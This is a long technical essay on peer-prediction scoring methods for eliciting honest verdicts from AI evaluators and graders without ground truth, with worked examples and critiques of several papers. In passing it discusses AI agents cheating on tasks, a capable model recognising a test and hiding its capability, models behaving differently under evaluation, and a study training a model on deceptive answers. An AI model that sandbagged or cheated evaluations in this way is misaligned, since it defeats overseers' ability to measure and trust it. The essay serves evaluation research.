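| Recorded verdict | "No" | "Yes" |
| Score of the first forecast | 0.832 | 0.884 |
| Score of the second forecast | 0.564 | 0.675 |
| Total | 1.40 | 1.56 |

Witkowski and Parkes work through Anna's half of this example with a buyer who is disappointed by a camera while the next buyer is happy with it. They print a payment of 1.54, but their formula gives

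(2 × 0.59 − 0.59²) + (2 × 0.34 − 0.34²) = 1.40

The printed figure is what she would receive if the next buyer had been disappointed too. Witkowski and Parkes's earlier *Peer Prediction with Private Beliefs* contains the same slip, which doesn't affect their proof.

### Why honesty is an equilibrium

Suppose Ben is honest. Whatever his prior, a "yes" raises his forecast of another "yes" and a "no" lowers it, so the scorer records the verdict his test actually gave. Anna can't influence that verdict, so under a strictly proper score her best answer is the probability she gives to its being "yes". That probability is 0.59 when she makes her first report and 0.34 after her own "no".

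She also can't gain by adjusting one report to suit the other. Her payment is the sum of the two scores, so she has no reason to make her first forecast worse on purpose, as she would if she were paid for improvement. The verdict that the scorer infers from her change of mind affects only the person whose forecasts are scored against it.

The proof uses Anna's own prior. The only thing it assumes about Ben's is that a "yes" would raise his forecast and a "no" would lower it. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium even if every evaluator has a different prior and nobody knows the others' priors. Eva can now safely report what she found. After a "yes", her forecast rises from 0.17 to 0.43, and reporting a slight fall instead would lower her expected score by about 0.07.

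The quadratic score suits this method because it is never negative. Losses under the logarithmic score can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed bonus could offset all of them.

### How strong the incentives are

An evaluator could skip the test and give almost the same forecast twice. Write p for her forecast before testing and D for the gap between the forecasts she would make after a "yes" and after a "no". By testing and reporting honestly, she improves her expected score by

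p(1 − p)D²

which is 0.044 for Anna and 0.027 for Ben. If testing costs each of them $100 worth of time, the sponsor has to pay about $2,300 per unit of score to make it worthwhile for Anna, and about $3,700 for Ben. Miller and colleagues' method needed only about $1,400 for Anna. There, someone who skipped the test had to guess a verdict and accept the forecast that came with it, whereas here she can simply report her prior. A sponsor who doesn't know the evaluators' priors can't calculate these amounts in advance, so it may pay too little without realising.

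Forecasters also lose little by hiding a verdict under the basic method. If Anna's test result is "yes", she can report 0.58 instead of 0.76, and the scorer will record a "no". This lowers her expected score by about 0.03, compared with 0.18 under Miller and colleagues' method. If she would privately gain $100 from a recorded "no", the sponsor has to pay roughly $3,000 per unit of score to outweigh that gain, instead of $560.

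The scorer can also miss small changes. Someone who shares Anna's view of tests but is already 98% sure of the capability would move only from 0.786 to 0.798 after a "yes". Witkowski and Parkes suggest letting people answer on a scale from 0 to 10 points. If she had to give whole points, she would answer 8 both times, and the scorer would learn nothing. In such cases, they suggest paying her as usual but not scoring anyone else against her. If she could answer in finer steps but each answer varied randomly by about three percentage points, the scorer would record the wrong verdict almost 40% of the time.

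Occasional errors of this kind don't ruin the incentives. Suppose Anna thinks the scorer will record the opposite of Ben's verdict 10% of the time. Her best forecasts are 0.57 before testing and 0.37 after a "no". Both are closer to one half than they would be without errors, but her forecast still falls after a "no", as it should.

### Reporting a verdict instead of a second forecast

Many evaluators would find it more natural to say "yes" or "no" after a test than to revise a probability. Witkowski and Parkes's shadow mechanism lets them answer this way. The scorer constructs the second forecast, called a shadow posterior, from the first forecast and the yes-or-no answer.

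The simplest way to construct it would be to add a fixed amount δ to the first forecast after a "yes" and subtract δ after a "no", and then to score both numbers. But Anna's first report would then affect both scores, and 0.59 would no longer be her best answer. She expects more "yes" verdicts than "no" verdicts, so with δ = 0.2 the adjustments would raise the second number by 0.036 on average. She would compensate by reporting 0.572, which takes off half of that amount. In general, her best first report would be

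p + δ(1 − 2p)/2

This depends only on her forecast p and on δ, which the scorer chose, so the scorer can make the correction for her. Anna honestly reports 0.59, the scorer changes it to 0.572, and the second number becomes 0.772 after a "yes" or 0.372 after a "no". These are close to her real forecasts of 0.764 and 0.339.

A more compact form needs only one score. Write x = 1 for a "yes" and x = 0 for a "no". Anna receives the quadratic score

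R((1 − 2δ)y + 2δx, Ben's verdict)

The scored number is a weighted average of her first forecast and her verdict. With δ = 0.2, this average is 0.754 after a "yes" and 0.354 after a "no". If she says "no" and Ben says "yes", she receives 0.58.

Witkowski and Parkes state without proof that honesty is best in the compact form, but a short proof is possible. The quadratic score penalises the squared distance between the number being scored and the forecast that the evaluator actually holds. After a "yes", her real forecast is p + D(1 − p), and an honest report produces p + 2δ(1 − p). After a "no", they are p − Dp and p − 2δp. Her expected loss compared with a perfect report is therefore

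p(1 − p)(D − 2δ)² if she reports honestly

p(1 − p)D² or more if she plans to give the same verdict whatever happens

p(1 − p)(D + 2δ)² or more if she plans to reverse her verdict

Honest reporting has the smallest loss when 0 < δ < D. If she gives her verdict honestly, her best first report is p, unless δ = 0.5, in which case the first report drops out of the formula and any number would do.

The shadow posterior increases the penalty for hiding a warning. If Anna's test result is "yes" and she reports "no", the scorer uses 0.354 instead of 0.754, and she loses 0.17. She would lose about a fifth of that under the basic method, where she could get a "no" recorded by reporting a forecast just below her first one.

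### Choosing δ

The price of this simplicity is that the sponsor has to know something about the priors after all. It needs a δ smaller than every evaluator's D:

| | Forecast before testing | After a "yes" | After a "no" | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.59 | 0.764 | 0.339 | 0.425 |
| Ben | 0.34 | 0.571 | 0.221 | 0.349 |
| Eva | 0.17 | 0.429 | 0.117 | 0.313 |

For Anna and Ben, any δ below 0.349 works. If Eva joins them, the limit falls to 0.313. Witkowski and Parkes also allow δ to equal D, but an evaluator may then do just as well by always giving the same verdict, so the sponsor should keep δ below D. The longer form, with two scores, allows a δ twice as large.

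Suppose Carla has little faith in tests. She thinks the model has the capability with probability 0.5, and she expects a "yes" with probability 0.6 if it does and 0.4 if it doesn't. Her forecast would only move from 0.50 to 0.52 or 0.48, so her D is 0.04. With δ = 0.2, honest reports would produce 0.70 or 0.30, which are far more extreme than her own forecasts. Because 0.6 × 0.17 + 0.4 = 0.50, she would do better to report 0.17 before testing and then say "yes" whatever she found, which would make both reports worthless.

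By the algebra for Anna's first update,

D = (a − b)² q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))

where q is the evaluator's belief in the capability, and a and b are the chances of a "yes" with and without it. D is small for people who distrust tests and for people who are nearly certain about the capability. Both kinds of people are common in arguments about AI. The sponsor could set δ very low to accommodate them, but this also weakens the incentive to report the right verdict. The basic method has no such limit. However, the evaluator who is 98% sure would gain only about 0.0005 from testing under it, so she has little reason to bother.

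### Results that are more than "yes" or "no"

Both methods assume that an evaluator's signal has only two values. Witkowski and Parkes made this assumption partly because more values would require people to report whole probability distributions. Many AI evaluations produce a score or one of several risk ratings, and a rise in one forecast isn't enough to tell which of, say, four ratings an evaluator reached.

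A sponsor could ask whether the result passes a threshold, but Anna will still know more about her test than whether the model passed. Suppose she distinguishes clear passes from marginal ones, where the model barely finished the task:

| Result of Anna's test | Probability if the model has the capability | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 0.75 | 0 |
| Marginal pass | 0.05 | 0.10 |
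| Fail | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Both kinds of pass count as a "yes", so her chances of a "yes" are still 0.8 with the capability and 0.1 without it. But a marginal pass lowers her belief in the capability from 0.70 to 0.54, and her forecast of Ben's "yes" from 0.59 to 0.48. The basic method would record her "yes" as a "no". In the compact form with δ = 0.2, she would do better to say "no", because 0.48 is closer to 0.354 than to 0.754.

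The sponsor could reduce this problem by choosing a threshold that marginal results rarely reach, or by asking about the evaluator's overall judgement instead of the test result. Even then, two evaluators may mean different things by a "yes". Waggoner and Chen (2013) similarly point out in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that two people who give a restaurant four stars may expect very different ratings from other diners.

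### Beliefs about other people's tests

So far, Anna has assumed that Ben's test behaves like her own. The basic method works under a weaker condition. Write a′ and b′ for the chances she gives Ben's test of saying "yes" with and without the capability. After her own "yes", which had probability f, her forecast of his "yes" changes by

(a − b)(a′ − b′) q(1 − q) / f

The change is positive as long as she thinks both tests return "yes" more often for capable models than for incapable ones, even if Ben's test is much worse than hers.

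If Anna thinks Ben learns nothing from his test (a′ = b′), her forecast doesn't move, and the scorer can't learn what she found. This is a bigger problem when one evaluator has skills the others lack. For example, if Ben's reports are the same whether or not the model has an obscure flaw, payments based on them can't reward Anna for finding it. Waggoner and Chen use such a case to prove that no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for everyone without some assumption about what the evaluators know.

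A forecast can even move the wrong way. Suppose Carla has disguised her own test so that the model can't recognise it, but believes that a capable model would recognise Ben's test and hide what it can do. She expects his test to return "yes" with probability 0.05 if the model has the capability and 0.10 if it doesn't. If she otherwise has Anna's prior, a "yes" on her own test lowers her forecast of a "yes" on Ben's from 0.065 to 0.053, so the scorer wrongly records her result as a "no".

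Radanovic and Faltings (2015), in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, prove that no scoring method can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy if people may hold any beliefs about how others reach their verdicts. Their proof compares someone who expects others to see what she sees with someone who expects them to see the reverse. After a "yes", the second person can expect the same verdicts from others as the first person does after a "no", so the same report is best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

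Apollo Research's experience with Claude 4.6 shows that worries about models behaving differently under test are no longer unusual. Before testing, a sponsor could at least ask each evaluator whether a "yes" from her own test would raise or lower her forecast of the other evaluators' verdicts. If she expects it to lower her forecast, the sponsor could pay her a flat fee to report her findings.

### Evidence that arrives at the wrong time

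Anna's own test result should be the only new evidence she gets between her two forecasts. She may have read about the model for months before the first forecast, and whatever she learned is part of her prior.

Suppose that after Anna's first forecast, the developer publishes an impressive demonstration, and her belief in the capability rises from 0.70 to 0.95. Her test result is then "no". This lowers her forecast of Ben's "yes" to 0.67, which is still above the 0.59 she first reported, so the scorer records a "yes". In the compact form with δ = 0.2, she would also do better to say "yes". The sponsor could avoid this by collecting the first forecast again after the demonstration and before she sees her result. Her forecast would then fall from 0.77 to 0.67, and the scorer would correctly record a "no".

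News that reaches all the evaluators between their forecasts can also distort the payments. Anna would expect the demonstration to raise Ben's forecast whatever his test result, so she would earn money by predicting how he reacts to news. If the news were the published result of the evaluation the sponsor cares about, the sponsor would not need peer prediction.

Evaluators also have a reason to test too early, so the sponsor can't rely on them to wait. If Anna tests the model before making her first forecast, she can report 0.76 or 0.34 in that forecast, which improves its expected score from 0.76 to 0.80. Her second forecast then matches her first, or differs only by the minimum the rules require, and the scorer learns nothing from it.

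Witkowski and Parkes (2014) note in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* that requiring temporal separation rules out opinion polls, because people already hold their opinions when the pollster arrives. A publicly available model poses the same problem, because the evaluators may have already tried it. Temporal separation is easiest to enforce for an unreleased model, when the developer or the government controls who gets access and when.

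### Certain forecasts that pay more than honesty

Like most methods that never check a report against an outcome, the basic method has equilibria in which the reports contain no information. Suppose everyone reports 0.99 before testing and 1 afterwards. The scorer records a "yes" for all of them, and each person receives 0.9999 + 1 = 1.9999. Honest evaluators expect much less (1.56 for Anna and 1.58 for Ben), and they have to do the tests. If people must answer in whole percentages and give two different forecasts, nobody can gain by being the only one to report something else.

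Reporting 0.01 before and 0 after earns just as much and always produces a "no". Evaluators who want to please a developer could therefore hide every warning and still earn more than by reporting honestly. The compact form has the same weakness. Someone who forecasts 1 and says "yes" earns 1 if everyone else does the same, while Anna would earn about 0.80 by being honest.

One remedy that Waggoner and Chen discuss is to include someone who can be trusted to report honestly. Suppose the sponsor secretly scores each person against a trusted evaluator with probability 0.1, and everyone else is still claiming to be certain of a "yes". Anna's best first forecast is now

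0.9 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.959

and her best second forecast is 0.976 after a "yes" and 0.934 after a "no". Her forecasts again move in the direction of her real verdict, so the scorer can read it. If testing were free, the arrangement would fall apart as others followed the same reasoning.

But testing costs money, and the incentive to test is now tiny. Knowing her own result would improve Anna's expected score by 0.1² × 0.044, or about 0.0004. To repay $100 spent on testing, the sponsor would have to offer about $230,000 per unit of score. If it paid nine times as much for comparisons with the trusted evaluator as for the others, it would need only about $5,100 per unit for ordinary comparisons. A sponsor that has a trusted evaluator for every model could score everyone against her verdict alone, and then it wouldn't need to infer anything from the others' forecasts.

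### What the sponsor learns

The method elicits beliefs about what other evaluators will find, which can differ greatly from beliefs about the model. For example, someone who is certain that the model is dangerous, but thinks other people's tests would discover this only one time in five, would honestly report 0.20, even though their probability that the model is dangerous is 1.

The recorded verdicts are easier to use. Witkowski and Parkes suggest publishing the percentage of "yes" verdicts and letting each reader combine it with her own prior. Suppose a government gives the capability an even chance and agrees with Anna about how tests behave. One "yes" and one "no" would raise its probability to

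(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.64

The method gives people a reason to reveal their evidence, but readers with different priors will still draw different conclusions from it.

It can also make the evidence less varied. If Anna reran Ben's test with the same tasks and scaffold, her second forecast would score close to 1 instead of the 0.80 she expects from an independent test, so she would earn more by copying the most popular test than by designing a better one. The sponsor could prevent this by assigning each evaluator a different set-up.

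### Use on AI evaluations so far

No published work seems to have used this method to collect verdicts from people who evaluate AI systems. Witkowski and Parkes wrote in 2012 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used even the original peer prediction method in practice. They were somewhat encouraged by a 2011 study by Shaw and co-authors, in which ordinary Mechanical Turk workers managed to give both an answer and a prediction of other people's answers. Those workers were using the Bayesian Truth Serum, so the study doesn't show whether people would understand a payment that depends on how their forecasts change.

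*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) comes closest to this approach. It uses a different peer prediction method, by Schoenebeck and Yu, to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer a question. Another model, called an expert, states how likely one of the answers is before and after seeing a second answer. The expert receives the sum of the logarithms of these two probabilities, which resembles the sum of scores in the basic method. The model that wrote the second answer is rewarded for how much its answer raised the expert's probability. But the scorer already has the full answers, so it doesn't have to infer a verdict from whether a probability rose or fell.

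A first trial with human evaluators could use models for which a definitive result will arrive later. The sponsor could pay the evaluators by the before-and-after method, keep logs of their tests, and count how often the recorded verdicts matched what the tests had shown. The logs would reveal misreporting even if the tests turned out to be wrong about the model.

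## Large pools and repeated tasks in place of a shared prior

The before-and-after method requires each evaluator to make a forecast before she sees her evidence, which is impractical if she has hundreds of items to judge. Two other substitutes for a shared prior don't require this initial forecast. One relies on many similar tasks and the other on many participants.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

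Suppose a sponsor has several hundred transcripts of an AI agent at work and wants to know in which of them the agent cheated. Anna and Ben each mark some of the transcripts "yes" or "no", and a few transcripts go to both. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, propose to pay Anna

agreement on a shared transcript − chance agreement on unrelated transcripts

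The first term is 1 if Anna and Ben give the shared transcript the same mark and 0 if they don't. For the second term, the scorer takes some of Anna's other transcripts and different ones of Ben's, and calculates how often two such marks would match. If Anna marked 3 out of 10 "yes" and Ben marked 2 out of 10 "yes", chance agreement is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

so Anna receives 0.38 if she agrees with Ben on the shared transcript and −0.62 if she doesn't.

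Now suppose that the agent cheated in 20% of the transcripts and that a grader who reads carefully is right 90% of the time. Honest graders then say "yes" to 26% of transcripts. Anna's average payment depends on what she does:

| What the graders do | Paid for plain agreement | Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Both read and report honestly | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Anna always says "no", Ben is honest | 0.74 | 0 |
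| Anna says "yes" at random 26% of the time, Ben is honest | 0.62 | 0 |
| Anna reads and reports the opposite, Ben is honest | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| Both always say "no" | 1.00 | 0 |

Plain agreement pays most when nobody reads anything. With the deduction, marks that have nothing to do with the transcript earn nothing on average. If p and q are the two graders' accuracies and h is the share of transcripts with cheating, honest graders expect

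2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)h(1 − h)

per transcript. (The formula that Dasgupta and Ghosh print for equally accurate graders lacks the factor of 2, which doesn't affect their argument.)

The sceptical Eva no longer has a reason to hide what she finds. Suppose she thinks the agent cheated in only 2% of the transcripts, then finds cheating in one. She gives Ben only a 22% chance of having marked it "yes", so if the sponsor paid for agreement alone, she would say "no". But she expects Ben to say "yes" to only 12% of transcripts overall. Her expected payment for saying "yes" now depends on the difference between 22% and 12%, so she does best by reporting what she found. The scorer takes the 12% from Ben's marks on other transcripts and doesn't need anyone's prior. Eva and Anna can disagree about how common cheating is and how accurate graders are, provided each believes that the others do better than a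 coin toss.

However, Anna has little incentive to read the transcripts if the behaviour is rare. If reading one takes $10 worth of her time, the sponsor has to pay about $49 per unit of score to make reading worthwhile when she expects cheating in 20% of transcripts, and about $400 when she expects it in 2%.

Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that universal guessing stops being an equilibrium if each grader has some chance, however small, of being compared with a trusted grader. The sponsor doesn't have to know which graders are trustworthy, but it may have to pay a lot. If everyone else guesses and the chance is 10%, Anna expects only 0.02 per transcript from reading, so the sponsor must pay about $490 per unit to cover her $10.

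### What the tasks and graders have to be like

The proof that no equilibrium pays more than honesty requires graders to treat all tasks alike before they put in any effort. Graders of AI agent transcripts probably break this condition, because they can see features such as length and file names at a glance. If Anna and Ben both say "yes" to every transcript longer than the median, they always agree on shared transcripts and agree half the time on unrelated ones. They each earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than twice what they would earn by reading. The sponsor could stop this trick by calculating chance agreement only from transcripts of similar length, but it probably won't think of every such feature.

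Graders may differ in skill. If Ben is right only 70% of the time, Anna's expected payment for honest reading falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but honesty is still her best choice. She would have less reason to read a transcript if she knew her partner on it was a poor grader, so the sponsor should assign partners at random and keep their identities secret. Each of her marks must also count equally often towards the deductions.

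Graders also see more than they can report. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study graders who form an impression on a continuous scale and say "yes" if it exceeds a threshold. In their main example, an impression is the sum of a component that all graders share and a personal error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Suppose the sponsor asks for a "yes" only on flagrant cases, setting a threshold that 24% of impressions exceed. A grader whose impression lies exactly at the threshold estimates a 34% chance that Ben will say "yes". Because this is higher than his overall rate of 24%, she gains by saying "yes", and so does a grader just below the threshold. As graders notice this, they gradually lower their threshold until they say "yes" to half of all transcripts.

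Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, only one threshold is an equilibrium in many of the cases that Frongillo and colleagues examine, so the sponsor can't choose how bad the behaviour must be to get a "yes". Paying for plain agreement does worse, because nearly any starting threshold in the same example drifts until everyone always gives the same mark.

### Ratings with more than two levels

Suppose graders rate the cheating in each transcript as "none", "minor" or "serious". On shared transcripts, Anna and Ben give these pairs of ratings with the following probabilities:

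| | Ben: none | Ben: minor | Ben: serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: none | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Anna: minor | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Anna: serious | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

If the sponsor pays for exact matches beyond chance, Anna will report minor cheating as serious. When she finds minor cheating, Ben says "minor" with probability 0.35, which is 0.15 above his overall rate for that answer. But he says "serious" with probability 0.50, which is 0.20 above his overall rate for that answer.

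Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and co-authors proposed in 2016, treats two ratings as agreeing if they occur together on shared transcripts more often than they would by chance, and then subtracts chance agreement as before. In this table, "minor" and "serious" count as agreeing with each other. Anna then expects 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35 from either rating, so she has no reason to exaggerate, but she also has no reason to distinguish minor cheating from serious cheating, which may be what the sponsor most wants to know. If graders differ in their habits, the scorer can estimate a separate table for each pair of graders, or for each pair of groups whose members have similar habits, but this takes many more shared transcripts.

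Frongillo and colleagues use correlated agreement to give the sponsor back some control over thresholds. Graders report on a finer scale, such as low, medium and high, and the sponsor decides afterwards which of these levels count as a "yes".

Another score uses the determinant of the table. For Anna and Ben's original yes-or-no marks, the determinant is 0.17 × 0.65 − 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.10 if both are honest and 0 if either always gives the same mark. A grader who garbles her marks can only move it closer to zero. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* applies a score of this kind to language models that judge another model's answers. The judges come from different base models, which should make shared errors less common but can't rule them out.

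### Correcting the score for noisy peers

All of these payments reward Anna for predicting or matching other graders. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) instead estimate the score she would have received if the truth were known. They use Ben's mark as a noisy copy of the truth and correct for his errors.

Let m be the probability that Ben misses cheating and f the probability that he sees cheating where there is none. Let S₁ be the proper score that Anna's forecast would earn if the agent cheated, and S₀ the score if it didn't. She receives

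[(1 − f)S₁ − mS₀] / (1 − m − f) if Ben says "yes"

[(1 − m)S₀ − fS₁] / (1 − m − f) if Ben says "no"

Suppose Anna gives cheating a probability of 0.7, so that her quadratic score would be 0.91 if the agent cheated and 0.51 if it didn't. With m = 0.2 and f = 0.1, she receives 1.02 if Ben says "yes" and 0.45 if he says "no". If the agent really cheated, Ben says "yes" 80% of the time, so her average is

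0.8 × 1.024 + 0.2 × 0.453 = 0.91

If it didn't cheat, her average is 0.51. On average she gets exactly what she would have gotten if scored against the truth, so she should report what she believes about the transcript, not what she expects Ben to say.

The correction makes individual scores noisier. Anna's score differs by 0.57 depending on Ben's mark, compared with 0.40 if the scorer knew the truth. If Ben made each kind of error 40% of the time, the difference would be 2.0.

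The scorer can estimate the error rates without knowing the truth about any transcript, if three graders mark each one. Suppose 24% of single marks are "yes", two graders both say "yes" on 13.6% of transcripts, and all three say "yes" on 10.32%. Then

(0.1032 − 0.136 × 0.24) / (0.136 − 0.24²) = 0.9

is the sum of the chances of a "yes" with and without cheating. If the sponsor knows that the agent cheated in 20% of the transcripts, the overall rate of 24% determines the two chances separately. They are 0.8 and 0.1, so m = 0.2 and f = 0.1. Liu and Chen prove that a fourth grader would add no further information.

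The sponsor can start with even less information, as long as it knows whether the agent cheated in more or less than half of the transcripts. From the same three percentages, it can work out the 0.8, the 0.1 and a split of 20% to 80%, but not which group of transcripts contains the cheating. The agent may have cheated in 20% of them and the graders are good, or it may have cheated in 80% and the graders systematically report the opposite.

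With enough graders and transcripts, honesty is Anna's best strategy whatever rules the other graders follow, as long as each of them applies the same rule to every transcript. This is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium. If the others' marks contain no information, the scorer can detect this and gives everyone zero. On seven sets of human judgements, Liu and Chen's scores ranked people similarly to scores that used the right answers. On data from a forecasting competition, they also came close to participants' real average Brier scores.

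The estimates assume that graders' errors are independent once we know the truth, and shared errors make graders look more reliable than they are. If the three graders were copies of one language model that gave identical marks, all three percentages would be 24%. The scorer would conclude that the model makes each kind of error 7% of the time, when it misses 20% of the cheating and raises false alarms on 10% of the honest runs.

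Anna also has to accept the scorer's estimates of Ben's error rates, though she and the scorer don't need to agree about any transcript. If she thinks Ben misses half of all cheating, but the scorer uses m = 0.2, her best report is 0.40 instead of 0.70.

### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

The second substitute, many participants, comes from *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, which Qiu, Carroll and Allen published in January 2026. An expert model gives the probability of one participating model's answer (the target) before and after it reads another's (the source). The expert receives the sum of the logarithms of the two probabilities, and the source receives

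ln(second probability / first probability)

The scorer repeats this for every combination of source, target and expert, and adds up the scores.

Suppose the answers are verdicts about the App Store task and everyone has Anna's prior. If the source says "yes", the expert raises its probability that the target says "yes" from 0.59 to 0.76. The source then gains 0.26 if the target says "yes" and loses 0.55 if it doesn't. A source whose own test gave a "yes" therefore expects to gain 0.07 by reporting it and to lose 0.31 by reporting "no".

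Qiu and colleagues prove that when everyone shares a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The source's expected score is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other, and nobody can make an answer more informative by distorting it.

If the only expert has Anna's prior, Eva again expects to do better by misreporting. After her own "yes", she gives the target a 43% chance of saying "yes", so she expects −0.20 from reporting honestly and +0.03 from saying "no".

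### The theorem without a shared prior

Qiu and colleagues' second theorem allows people like Eva. Every participant's and expert's prior must be an independent draw from the same population of priors. The scorer averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Two constants limit how much beliefs can vary:

- **L₀ limits differences between priors.** The probabilities that two priors give to the same answer differ by a factor of at most e^L₀.
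- **I₀ limits the influence of one answer on another.** Learning one participant's answer changes the probability of another's by a factor of at most e^I₀.

With probability 1 − δ, honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by lying, if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ)

where |A| is the number of possible answers. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1, two answers and δ = 0.05, this is

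320 × ln(20 + 40) ≈ 1,310

participants, and as many experts. The true requirement may be higher, because the proof relies on a term with ε² in the denominator, which by itself gives about 7,660.

These settings are generous. With L₀ = 1, two people's probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 2.7, but Anna and Eva already differ by a factor of 3.5 (0.59 against 0.17). An honest tester with Anna's prior expects to earn 0.09 per comparison, so a tolerance of 0.1 is larger than her expected score. With ε = 0.01, the formula requires about 17,500 participants. If the answers are free text of up to about a thousand characters, |A| is so large that the formula requires about 1.6 million participants even with ε = 0.1.

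A mixed group of experts can make honesty the better choice for Eva. If half of them share her prior and half share Anna's, she expects −0.05 from honestly reporting a "yes" and −0.09 from hiding it. But if only a tenth share her prior, she expects −0.17 from honesty and about zero from hiding her result. Adding more experts in the same proportions would not change this. The proof averages over the priors a participant might have drawn, so its guarantee seems to cover a typical participant but not one who knows she is unusually sceptical.

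In a 2026 talk on *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu and colleagues still list dropping the assumptions of a shared prior and perfect Bayesian reasoning as a question for future research. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that everyone applies Bayes' rule perfectly, replaces the shared prior with a shared population of priors, and gives only an approximate guarantee.

### What the experiments tested

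Qiu and colleagues used far smaller pools in their experiments than the theorem requires. They drew the questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The questions had known answers, which the scoring method did not use.

| Experiment | Participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to be truthful | 4 | 1 |
| Comparing models of different sizes | 3 | 1 |
| Combining several experts | not the variable tested | up to 6 |

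In the training experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and a rough measure of its size. The researchers then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The model regained most of the lost accuracy, although the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from a model that judged each answer directly worked less well, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

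In the size comparison, Llama models with 405 billion parameters tended to score higher than those with 70 billion, which tended to score higher than those with 8 billion. Other tests compared honest answers with answers from models instructed to deceive. Peer prediction separated the two best when the expert was much smaller than the participants. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the question alone, so its predictions depend more on the source and get worse when the source is misleading.

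However, a small expert isn't just sufficient but sometimes necessary. In a further test with participants of between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct:

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
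| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to earn higher scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers. That is sensible, but a sponsor then needs some verified results after all, and an expert that works on those questions may fail on harder ones. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

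The method can also favour whichever group is larger. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored better when the groups were equal, but results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The main results held up when the participants came from different model families, so similar wording among honest models doesn't seem to explain them.

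These results are encouraging about small experts, but they are little evidence for or against the second theorem. The pools were hundreds of times too small, and in most tests the models were honest or deceptive because of a prompt, not to earn a higher score. All the models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Why no method works for every kind of evidence

Zhang and Chen showed in 2014 that no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for every information structure, meaning every possible set of probabilities connecting people's signals. If two findings leave Anna with the same beliefs about everyone else's reports, payments based on those reports can't strictly reward her for distinguishing between the findings in her own report. The same obstacle arises in Waggoner and Chen's case of a flaw that only one evaluator can find.

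Each method therefore has to exclude some cases. Dasgupta and Ghosh require graders who are right more than half of the time, and Liu and Chen also need to know which answer is more common. Qiu and colleagues' theorems don't conflict with the limit, because they guarantee only that Anna can't gain (or can't gain much) by lying, not that she would lose by it.

An evaluator may be the only person who has found a new way for a model to cheat. For this case, Qiu and colleagues suggest in their talk making the group so large and varied that she can never be sure she is the only one who knows. They call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

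## Scoring long-range AI forecasts against other forecasters

Some AI forecasts won't resolve for decades. Others depend on a judgement, such as whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at almost any mental work. A sponsor who wants to score such forecasts now can compare them with other people's judgements.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If her payment falls in proportion to the squared distance, her best forecast is her expected value for that median.

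Suppose Anna thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, but she expects the other group's median to be 10%. She should report 10%, because reporting 30% would add 0.2² = 0.04 to her expected loss. If she also cares about being right for its own sake, she will report a number in between, such as 20% if she gives the truth and the prize equal weight, or 12% if the prize matters nine times as much. A bigger prize may encourage more research, but it moves her report further from what she believes.

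Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters won't expect bias from a group with a strong record. That is reasonable when the new questions resemble the ones in that record, but someone can be very good at forecasting elections and still start from a different prior about AI.

Their argument for honesty also depends on people expecting careful work to lead to one answer. They imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and nobody would gain by changing alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always works hard, and everyone expects hard work to produce the same answer, only the careful answer is stable. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two groups still disagreed after eight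 weeks of work, with one at 0.12% and the other at 20%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. For AI risk, people might find it easier to settle on the median of a well-known survey.

Sharing a prior does not fully solve the problem. Suppose Anna and Ben share her prior from the App Store example and must each report a probability that the model has the capability. After a "yes", Anna believes 0.95. But Ben's test might say "no", so if he is honest, she expects his report to average

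0.76 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.34 = 0.81

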